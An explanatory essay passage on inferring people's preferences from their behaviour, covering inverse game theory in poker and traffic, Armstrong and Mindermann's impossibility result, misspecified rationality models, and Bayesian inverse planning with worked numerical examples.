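4. Among these, choose the prediction with the highest entropy, as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model.

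If the real drivers had little to regret by their own standards, the predicted drivers will have little to regret by those standards too, even though nobody knows what the standards are. The prediction can also include coordination between drivers, such as the kind a traffic light might produce.

One test of the method used seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which makes over 16,000 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to overtake it. A second test measured the error of the predictions after the game was changed. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction would score about 2.7.

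| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New motorway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used the same features but took no account of regret.

A longer version, *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013), adds real data, including 2,205 records of whether six hotel chains opened or closed hotels in Texas counties. Compared with simple frequencies, the inverse equilibrium method reduced prediction error by 6.3%, while maximum-entropy IRL, which treats each chain as a lone decision-maker, reduced it by 4.3%. The two methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act, so the inverse equilibrium method's advantage came entirely from predicting which one would.

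These results are evidence that it helps to model how players respond to each other, but not that the method correctly infers the players' preferences. The researchers had set the simulated drivers' preferences themselves, but they reported only how well the method predicted the drivers' choices, not how close its estimated weights came to the true ones.

### What noisy rationality adds and what it costs

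In an exact equilibrium, Dan's bluffing rate reveals nothing about how much he likes to bluff. This changes if he is noisily rational, because he then bluffs more often when bluffing is worth more to him. If he bluffs with a fraction *x* of his weak hands,

ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *b* × (average gain from bluffing instead of checking)

where *b* measures how consistently he chooses the better action, as in the toll example. If every player chooses this way and correctly expects the others to do so, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*.

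Suppose Dan bluffs with a third of his weak hands and the opponent calls 60% of the time. In money, a bluff loses 20 chips on average. The left side of the equation is −0.69, so the extra value Dan places on a bluff must be 20 − 0.69/*b*.

| Assumed consistency *b* | Extra value Dan places on a bluff |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −14.7 chips |
| 0.035 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 chips |
| Perfectly consistent | 20 chips |

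The same play can therefore mean that Dan dislikes bluffing, is indifferent to it or enjoys it, depending on how consistent we assume he is. A second bet size could show which is true, as a second toll did, if his consistency and his taste for bluffing stayed the same.

The ambiguity is worse if we don't know the size of any payoff. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a careful player at low stakes can look exactly like an erratic player at high stakes, because doubling all the payoffs and halving *b* leaves every probability unchanged. They remove the ambiguity by assuming the overall size of the payoff weights is known. If that assumption is wrong, they can still recover the relative importance of the features, but their estimates of the stakes and the players' consistency will be wrong.

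Noisy play also provides too few equations to find every payoff. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, the game has *mn* possible outcomes. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* that the frequencies of the players' actions supply only *m* + *n* − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that makes 18 equations for 100 payoffs. They prove that observers can still find the payoffs if these depend on a few known features and the equations are varied enough to determine each feature's weight. Observers would also need to know *b* and assume that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

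Under that last assumption, a single payoff table describes both players, so there is no need to ask whose payoffs a bluffing rate reveals. But the assumption excludes the possibility that Dan enjoys bluffing, because his enjoyment doesn't lower his opponent's payoff.

These equations also assume that Dan knows how often the opponent calls. Suppose he believes the rate is 50% when it is really 60%. He then expects a bluff to break even in chips. With *b* at 0.1, his play would imply a dislike of bluffing equivalent to losing about 7 chips, but an observer who assumed he knew the true rate would infer an enjoyment equivalent to winning about 13.

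Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, used a quantal response equilibrium to study a very simple form of poker. Each player puts in 10 chips and gets one card from a deck of four. A player can bet another 10 chips, and can bluff with a low card. The researchers made some cards more likely than others and used a program to estimate the probabilities from the betting. The program started with an initial estimate, computed the resulting equilibrium, compared it with the observed bets and adjusted the estimate.

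The program recovered four card weights, but only three were independent because the weights add up to one. It did not recover the players' payoffs. The researchers gave it the rules and the stakes and fixed *b* at 1. They report its accuracy only in graphs of the mean squared error, averaged over five runs for each of three decks. The error shrank as the program observed more hands.

Ling and colleagues suggest that the method is useful for learning what players believe about the deck, which may differ from the cards actually dealt. This works only because the stakes are known. Each entry in the game's payoff table is the probability of a deal multiplied by the chips at stake, and the players' bets depend only on the product. A follow-up, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), used one-card poker to estimate the players' rationality instead of the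 card probabilities.

The program did recover payoffs in two other games. In one, an attacker chose between two targets and a defender divided five guards between them. The program estimated each target's value from the defender's choices alone, which was possible because the model assumed the defender lost whatever the attacker gained. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 observations clearly improved the predictions but did not bring the estimated payoffs closer to the true ones.

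### Players who are hard to read

The simulated players in these experiments did not try to hide anything, but real poker players have good reason to. Frey, Williams and Albino (2016), in *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, analysed 1.75 million two-player hands of online Texas hold'em. They compared players who made money on average with the worse half of the losing players. Only 10–15% of all players made money.

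For each group, they measured how much information about a player's bets came from the player's own cards, from the opponent's bets, and from the two combined. An example shows why the combination matters. Suppose a player with strong cards raises after a large bet and folds after a small one, but does the opposite with weak cards. If strong and weak cards are equally likely, knowing only the opponent's bet predicts the player's action no better than a coin toss, while knowing the cards as well predicts it perfectly.

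The winners' bets were no harder to predict than the losers' when both the player's cards and the opponent's bets were known. But more of the information about the winners' bets came from combining the two, and less came from the opponent's bets alone. An opponent who cannot see the cards therefore has less information for predicting the winners' bets. Most hands ended without the player showing their cards, which could have distorted the results, but the researchers found the same pattern using only the hands in which players did show them.

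The winners may not have been hiding anything on purpose. Frey and colleagues accept that the concealment could be a side effect of thinking more carefully about how the cards and bets fit together. It is also incomplete, because players sometimes have to show their cards at the end of a hand, and an opponent who sees enough of these hands could work out how they play.

A player can be hard to read without being skilled. *Poker has a 'tell' about strategic thinkers* (Cole, 2018) quotes Albino, a former professional player, as saying that beginners have an initial advantage because they are unpredictable, but that opponents eventually learn their habits.

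Hidden cards are a serious problem for inferring payoffs. The equation for Dan's bluffing requires the share of weak hands that he bets, but a public record may show only that he bet 60 hands out of 100. He could also deliberately bluff badly for an hour so that people call his strong hands later, and an observer might wrongly conclude that he loves bluffing. Southey and colleagues left opponents who learn, and the problem of deceiving them, to later work.

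### Demonstrators who want to be understood

Unlike opponents, people who teach a robot have an incentive to reveal their goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats this as a game in which a human and a robot both act to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the paper's proof that a human who acts as if alone, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes, does not in general get the best result.

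Suppose a person values a basket of apples at 3, pears at 2 and plums at 0. The person picks one basket, and then a robot picks ten more after the apples have run out. Someone acting alone would pick apples. The robot would then have to guess between pears and plums, so its ten baskets would be worth 10 on average, for a total of 13. If the person picks pears, the first basket is worth only 2, but the robot picks pears too and its ten baskets are worth 20, for a total of 22.

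*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the human is not perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches the robot, and the robot gets better results for the human by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. The algorithm computes the human's strategy as well as the robot's, so real people may not teach this way.

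The robot also has to interpret the person's choice as teaching. If it treated the basket of pears as an ordinary choice, it would infer that the person prefers pears to apples and pick the wrong fruit when apples were available again.

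## One poker hand that fits opposite goals

The robot that treated the basket of pears as an ordinary choice misunderstood how the person chose, and so misunderstood what the person wanted. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a program could not work out both just by watching people, however long it watched. He illustrated the problem with a poker hand that Xavier O'Rourke had devised.

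### Alice's four tens

Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, in which players combine their private cards with five shared cards. Everyone else has folded. Alice has four tens, and Bob has just raised in the last round of betting. Alice does not have enough money to raise again, so she can only call or fold.

Bob can beat Alice with only one combination of private cards, which would give him a straight flush. Alice can see seven of the 52 cards, so Bob could have any of 990 two-card combinations, and the odds against that one are 989 to 1. But Bob has been playing this hand very confidently. Alice might go by the odds and think he has the weaker hand, or she might take his confidence as a sign that he has the straight flush.

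She might also want either to win money or to seduce Bob. She may think that letting Bob win will make him more receptive to her advances later in the evening, and in that case she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

| | Alice thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Alice thinks Bob has the straight flush |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

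If Alice calls, she may want money and expect to win it, or want Bob to win and expect him to. If she folds, she may want to keep her money because she thinks Bob has a straight flush, or want Bob to win and think she would have beaten him. Either action rules out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but leaves both goals and both beliefs possible.

An observer's conclusion therefore depends on how they assume Alice thinks. A program that assumed she goes by the odds would infer from a call that she wants money. If it assumed she goes by Bob's manner, it would infer the opposite.

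### Watching longer, asking her and allowing more actions

Armstrong argues that Alice's play earlier in the evening may not reveal her goal. If she wanted Bob all along, she might still have played hard for money at first, because he would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent. Her behaviour afterwards may not reveal it either, since a player who mainly wanted money might accept Bob as a consolation prize.

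The observer could also ask her, but she might not answer truthfully, because people have strong motives to mislead others about whom they are attracted to and how they play poker. Admitting that she wanted to lose could spoil her plan, and explaining how she reads opponents could cost her money in later games.

Another suggestion is to let Alice raise as well, so that her choice would better separate the four combinations of belief and goal. Armstrong accepts this but points out that a more realistic game also allows more beliefs and more goals. Alice might have a theory about how Bob would respond to a raise, or she might want some money and some of Bob's goodwill. Three possible beliefs and three possible goals make nine combinations, which is too many for three actions to separate.

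In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong later conceded that if Alice were a real person, we could expect to learn her goal by observing more of her behavior, such as how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. The last is the clearest test, because if Alice sees that Bob has nothing and then folds, she can't be trying to win money.

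That conclusion still assumes that someone who knows the cards will do what gets her what she wants. That is hard to doubt in Alice's case, but Armstrong's general argument is about what an observer could infer without any such assumption.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. One is a reward function, *R*. The other is a *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as beliefs, skill, biases and mistakes. It is a rationality model that the observer has to infer instead of assuming. A planner and a reward fit the person's policy *π* if

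*p*(*R*) = *π*

They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation would add nothing. They prove that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces *π* whatever the reward is. So any goal is compatible with anything a person does.

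Three pairs reproduce any policy. The last column applies them to Ada, who called every £1 bet.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces *π* | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and calls by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in *π*, 0 for any other | She wants to call for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in *π*, 0 for any other | She hates calling and always does what she hates |

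The trick in the last row works on sensible explanations too. For any planner *p*, define its opposite, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward as if it had the other sign, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

If Ada wants money and is good at getting it, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to lose money and is equally bad at losing it. Alice's hand is a more natural example. Changing her goal reverses her action, and also changing her belief about Bob's cards reverses it back, so the same action fits either goal.

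The taxi drivers' rewards were ambiguous even when the observer knew how drivers choose, but watching them in enough different settings could remove most of that ambiguity. Observing more settings can't remove the ambiguity here, because the policy already covers every setting.

A program that acts on someone's behalf could do a lot of harm by choosing the wrong pair. Suppose the program has to play Alice's hand and knows that calling will win her 100 chips. If she wants money, folding costs her 100. If she wants Bob to win, calling is worse for her than folding by the same amount. If the program tosses a coin, it loses 50 on average either way.

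Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that nothing can do better than this in general. Whatever policy a program follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst policy does. This is because a policy's shortfall under *R* and its shortfall under −*R* add up to the whole gap between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of the two must be half the gap or more.

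### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out these explanations, absurd as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. That preference, called *Occam's razor*, is how scientists choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points.

They measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

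1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other. A program that produces a fitting pair therefore needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy and a few instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this". These pairs are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.
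3. A sensible pair also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. If the policy does not settle this, the sensible pair contains extra information and must be longer.
4. Reversing a sensible pair takes two minus signs, so the pair with the opposite goal is about as short as the sensible one.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest description of someone's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. An absurd explanation adds 100 bits to say "ignore the reward", while a sensible one adds 10,000 bits to describe the person's mistakes. The usual way of turning lengths into probabilities halves an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit, so the absurd explanation starts out 2^9,900 times as probable as the sensible one. Watching the person for longer won't reduce this advantage, because both explanations predict the same actions.

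The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. In one experiment, irrelevant information (the last digits of their social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's mistakes therefore includes information about whoever is judging them, and the person's own policy doesn't contain that information.

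*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes a related claim, that human values are irreducibly complex. Someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it only to avoid flu, so an observer who knows they want to avoid flu can infer that they want the vaccination. This would make the reward shorter and easier to learn. But it doesn't restore the sensible pair, because the observer has to assume that the person believes vaccines work and acts on that belief, and the description of the person's mistakes would be as long as before.

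Another objection, from a reader of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences*, is that separating goals from methods often makes a description shorter. When ice hockey teams change ends after the first period, for instance, the players' new behavior is much easier to describe if we have already separated what they want from how they play. A short description of a person might therefore contain such a separation anyway. Armstrong thought this possible and worth testing. But even if the shortest description of the policy has a part that corresponds to the person's goals, the explanation "ignore the reward and do this" can include that whole description in its planner, so the observer can't use simplicity to decide which part to call the reward.

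Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. If computing time counts as well as length, the planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy does. If only the reward has to be simple, a reward of zero is the simplest, and if only the planner has to be simple, few planners are simpler than "take the action with the highest immediate reward." Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex wouldn't rule out absurd pairs, because the planner could ignore the reward in some situations and the reward could favor the observed action in the others.

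The one real loophole is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest possible program, but they would already have to know which pair that was.

### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without another premise.

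Noisy rationality is an assumption of this kind, and the taxi study could not have inferred any preferences without it or something similar. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because people's mistakes are not just noise. They hope that weaker assumptions would suffice with enough data. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a red face and shouting indicate anger, and that regret shows a difference between what a person expected and what happened.

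In an invented ending to the poker hand, Alice calls, wins the pot and looks crestfallen. If we assume that people look crestfallen when they don't get what they hoped for, we can infer that she wanted to lose. Without that assumption, her expression is just another action that some planner could produce whatever her goal.

The assumptions can also affect whether we think someone has been manipulated. Suppose a person ignores a product until a program shows them a manipulative advertisement, and then buys it. One explanation is that the person is rational and wants the product in that situation. Another is that their preferences have not changed and the advertisement has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the same policy. A program that uses the first explanation will count the purchase as giving the person what they wanted.

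The strongest practical objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong accepts this and attributes the agreement to shared normative assumptions. For example, most of us agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk makes people less rational. A being could conceivably want Bob yet always behave exactly like a woman who wants money, both at the poker table and when Bob flirts with her. We ignore this possibility because such a being would not be human as we understand humans. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

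To show what happens without shared assumptions, he imagines an alien who studies humans and decides that we are sincere when we speak emotionally in public and merely polite when we speak calmly in private. If someone calmly explained her mistake to her in private, she would politely agree but not believe it, because she would take the explanation as politeness too.

Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people already make and giving them to a program. A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that this only moves the problem, because we would also have to infer from Alice's behaviour how she judges other people, so the same theorem applies. Armstrong agreed that extracting people's assumptions was no easier than extracting their momentary preferences, but did not think either was impossible. He pointed out that once a program had the assumptions, it could apply them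 to anyone, whereas learning one person's values does not reveal anyone else's.

The reader seems to be right that the proposal needs a starting point other than unlabelled behaviour. But this could be something ordinary, such as examples in which people have marked an action as a mistake or a person as disappointed. The theorem doesn't show how many examples a program would need. Armstrong leaves open whether a few would be enough, or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled together that even very many wouldn't separate them.

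### Looking inside Alice

The impossibility result concerns only what Alice does, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider two algorithms she might be using to decide. They change the cards so that Alice has a full house and loses only to four tens, but her choice is the same.

| | Algorithm for money | Algorithm for love |
|---|---|---|
| How Alice estimates her chance of winning | From her own cards and the shared cards | From Bob's behaviour |
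| When she calls | If the chance is above 50% | If the chance is below 50% |
| What she does on this hand | Calls | Calls |

Both algorithms call, one because the cards make Alice's chance of winning look high, and the other because Bob's confidence makes it look low. Anyone who could read the algorithms would say that Alice wants to win in the first case and to lose in the second.

This escapes the theorem because it uses evidence that is not in the policy. However, it depends on the parts of the algorithm being what their names suggest. Suppose one part, labeled "chance of winning", produces a lower number when Bob looks confident. If Alice regards Bob as a habitual bluffer, she takes his confidence as a sign of weak cards, and the label is wrong. A player who calls when that number is low would then be trying to win.

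Armstrong suggests ways to check whether part of the algorithm should be labelled an estimate of who has the better hand. The label is more reasonable if that part learns and corrects itself in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, and if the number it produces rises when Alice's own cards are better.

In *Learning human preferences*, he separates three kinds of knowledge about an agent:

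- *black-box* knowledge of what it does in every situation;
- *white-box* knowledge of the algorithm that produces this behaviour;
- *structured white-box* knowledge, which also includes what each part of the algorithm means.

Preferring simple explanations helps a great deal in inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not in working out what the algorithm's parts mean. In a diagram with boxes for beliefs, preferences and choosing an action, an observer could swap the labels on the beliefs and preferences boxes if both were connected in the same way. The observer could also extend the action box to cover nearly the whole agent, reducing the other two to wires that pass information along. This is again the planner that ignores the reward, and it is simpler because the observer doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the boxes.

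One reader asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, whether or not its programmer used the word. An observer who looks inside the algorithm therefore needs fewer assumptions, especially if its parts have rich connections to the outside world, but must still assume some link between those parts and what we mean by wanting.

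### When the rationality model is slightly wrong

People who study drivers or poker players don't seriously consider that their subjects might be trying to fail. A more realistic risk is that an observer's assumptions about how people choose are sensible but slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which of these errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

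If a program assumes that people always act optimally, any mistake they make will lead it to wrong conclusions. A program that assumes noisy rationality can still find a reward function with the right best policy, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if the rest of their behaviour does not follow the noisy-rationality formula. For instance, if three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a person who chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, the program would identify the best option correctly but wrongly rank the worst one second.

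If the program has to rank every policy correctly, the only harmless error is to misjudge how consistent the person is. The total value Dan placed on a bluff, compared with checking, was −0.69/*b*, where *b* is his assumed consistency. This is negative whatever *b* is, so an observer can tell that he preferred to check on balance. The earlier finding that Dan could like or dislike bluffing, depending on *b*, concerns how much he enjoys bluffing for its own sake. Misjudging *b* causes an error there because the observer has to subtract a known loss in chips from the total.

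In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how large the other errors can get. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

One of their theorems concerns the discount factor *β*, which determines how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a person acts optimally or noisily rationally with one discount factor, and the program assumes another. However close the two factors are, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The only exception is a world in which actions don't affect what happens next.

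They explain the theorem with an example that has three places. The numbers used here are invented and are not part of their example. A driver can go home directly or by way of a market. The direct road is worth 0.5 to her and each part of the market route is worth 0, so she goes directly. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the program assumes 0.91.

| | Going to the market | Going home from there | Total if *β* is 0.91 | Total if *β* is 0.90 |
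|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward the program might infer | 91 | −100 | 0 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the inferred reward makes the market route worth 0, so the program correctly predicts that she will take the direct road. But with her real discount factor, the same reward makes the market route worth 1, and anyone who used it to plan her journey would choose the wrong route for her. The same thing would happen with a smaller error, such as an assumed discount factor of 0.901, if the rewards were 901 and −1,000. These rewards differ from the true ones by potential shaping, which is harmless only if everyone uses the same discount factor.

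The same is true of errors about how the world responds to actions. Suppose that on ice, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, drift to one side or drift to the other. A reward of 1 for each result averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for drifting either way. If a program wrongly models a person on dry ground as walking on ice, it could infer either reward from a step to the right. But on dry ground every step goes straight, so stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

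Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. If *b* is 1, a person who gains 0.01 by calling will call 50.25% of the time, and one who loses 0.01 will call 49.75% of the time. Their goals are opposite, but it would take roughly 100,000 decisions to tell them apart reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this problem, because a reward function can be large in ways that affect no choice.

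These are all worst cases. There is no particular reason for a program to infer that someone loves arriving at the market and hates leaving it, and a program set to favor small rewards would not infer this. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards, as the taxi study did with its 22 features, may prevent some of the errors, provided the true reward is still included. Still, estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will nearly always have the discount factor slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other evidence about what people want.

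### People who are still learning

Most rationality models also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, which is wrong for anyone who is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from such a person under two assumptions. One of their examples is a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

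The weaker assumption is only that the viewer improves: her average loss per choice, compared with always watching the best kind of film, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then choose films for her almost as well as she can by assuming that whatever she watched last is worth something and everything else is worth nothing. The observer makes the same choices as she does, one step later, so its total loss exceeds hers by at most the loss from a single choice.

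Armstrong and Mindermann used this same kind of reward to show that any policy could look like a goal. The reward works well for choosing the viewer's next film but doesn't measure how much she likes each kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to measure this under the same assumption. If she ends up watching only thrillers, she may like comedies nearly as much or detest them.

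The stronger assumption is that she is noisily rational about her current estimate of each kind of film, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer how much she values each kind from the percentages she has watched so far. If these settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and *b* is 1, then thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's estimates become accurate over time if the observer knows *b* and the sum of the rewards. But if she watches comedies because she likes a change after two thrillers, the observer will see the same percentages and misjudge how much she likes each kind.

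## Preferences of people who are mistaken or weak-willed

The film viewer makes fewer mistakes as she finds out what she likes, but other people make the same mistake for years. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't help, because it treats mistakes as random, and the smoker's mistake is systematic.

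Evans and colleagues add false beliefs and temptation to the rationality model, so that a program can infer both along with the person's preferences. The researchers still have to decide which errors the model allows, because a program can't distinguish goals from mistakes by behaviour alone.

### Three explanations for one walk

In their example, a person looks for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut shop. On one walk, she takes the shortest route towards the cafe but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Wanting doughnuts doesn't explain this well, because the other branch was closer to her starting point, and neither does wanting to eat at the cafe.

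On another walk, she reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids this doughnut shop and goes past the noodle shop, which is closed. She may enjoy a longer walk. She may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Or she may have wanted to avoid the temptation of doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues represent temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. A higher *k* means the person is more impatient. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A constant discount factor *β* can't produce this change in preference, because each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

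Suppose that *k* is 1 and the doughnuts are worth 6 to her and are three steps away. The cafe is worth 10 and is two steps further on. (These numbers are invented.)

| Where she is | Doughnuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She sets out for the cafe and ends up eating doughnuts. An observer who knew *k* and the value of the doughnuts could infer that the cafe was worth between 9 and 18 to her. If it were worth less than 9, she would have preferred doughnuts from the start, and if more than 18, she would have walked past them. Evans and colleagues' model gave a similar result for the first walk. Unless her choices were very noisy, she valued the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not much more.

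This walker is called *naive* because she does not foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* walker has the same weakness but expects it, so she takes the longer route.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Bayesian inverse planning* works backwards from the route to the person who would have taken it.

1. List the possible walkers. Each one is a combination of values for the places to eat, beliefs about which are open, a level of impatience *k*, a type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all) and a level of noise.
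2. Give each combination a prior probability. Evans and colleagues treated all values within a fixed range as equally likely.
3. Simulate how each walker would plan, and calculate the probability that she would take the observed route.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. If *θ* is a combination, then *P*(*θ* | route) ∝ *P*(route | *θ*) *P*(*θ*).
5. To find out what she prefers, add up the probabilities of all the combinations that share a preference.

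An invented example shows how much beliefs can matter. A walker goes the long way past a closed noodle shop and eats at a cafe. Before seeing this, an observer thinks she is equally likely to like noodles or the cafe best, and that there is a 20% chance she wrongly believes the noodle shop is open.

If a walker knows that the noodle shop is closed, she has little reason to go past it on her way to the cafe. She does so 10% of the time if she likes the cafe best, and only 5% of the time if she likes noodles best, because her second choice might be doughnuts. But if she wants noodles and thinks the shop is open, there is a 60% chance that she will go there, find it closed and carry on to the cafe.

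| Likes best | Believes the noodle shop is | Prior | Chance of this route | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe | Closed | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Noodles | Closed | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cafe | Open | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Noodles | Open | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

A program that assumes she knows the shop is closed uses only the first two rows and gives odds of 2 to 1 that she likes the cafe best. A program that allows for a false belief uses all four rows. The noodle rows then add up to 0.08 out of 0.13, so there is a 62% chance that she likes noodles best. The chance that she thought the shop was open also rises, from 20% to 54%.

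The reversal depends on the prior probability of the false belief. If only one walker in 20 held it, the cafe would still be the better guess, with a probability of 56%.

### Do people reason this way?

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw one of the two walks. They knew the walker was well informed and had seen two earlier walks that suggested she liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Explanations in which she wanted variety, preferred doughnuts or liked a long walk scored lower.

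In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also assigned temptation a lower probability, because giving in to it requires the cafe's value to be in a narrow range, like the one from 9 to 18.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought she did. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, although the usual formula for 50 people gives about 14. Either margin includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. It does suggest that many people don't just count choices, since counting would favour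 doughnuts. A model without temptation also inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people infer preferences by reasoning backwards from a model of choice or by using rules of thumb. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made between bags of sweets. The chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For about half of the students, the choices were instead between sets of electric shocks, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

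Choosing X over four other single sweets is strong evidence that a person likes X. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it.

The researchers' model assumed that the value of a bag is the sum of the values of its contents and that people are noisily rational. It used Bayes' rule to infer how much the person liked X. The table compares the model's ordering of the cards with the students' average ordering. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same.

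| Account of how people judge | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference from a model of choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How likely the choice would be if the person liked X best | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How surprising the choice was | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Ten weighted features, tested on unseen cards | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The second account fails because it ignores other explanations. Someone offered only one bag is certain to take it whether or not they like X best.

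The features in the last account were simple facts, such as how many sweets the person gave up. A version designed to avoid overfitting scored 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks. A single feature was enough to match 21 of the 39 individual orderings of the shock cards better than the Bayesian model did. The evidence for Bayesian inference is therefore strong for sweets but much weaker for shocks.

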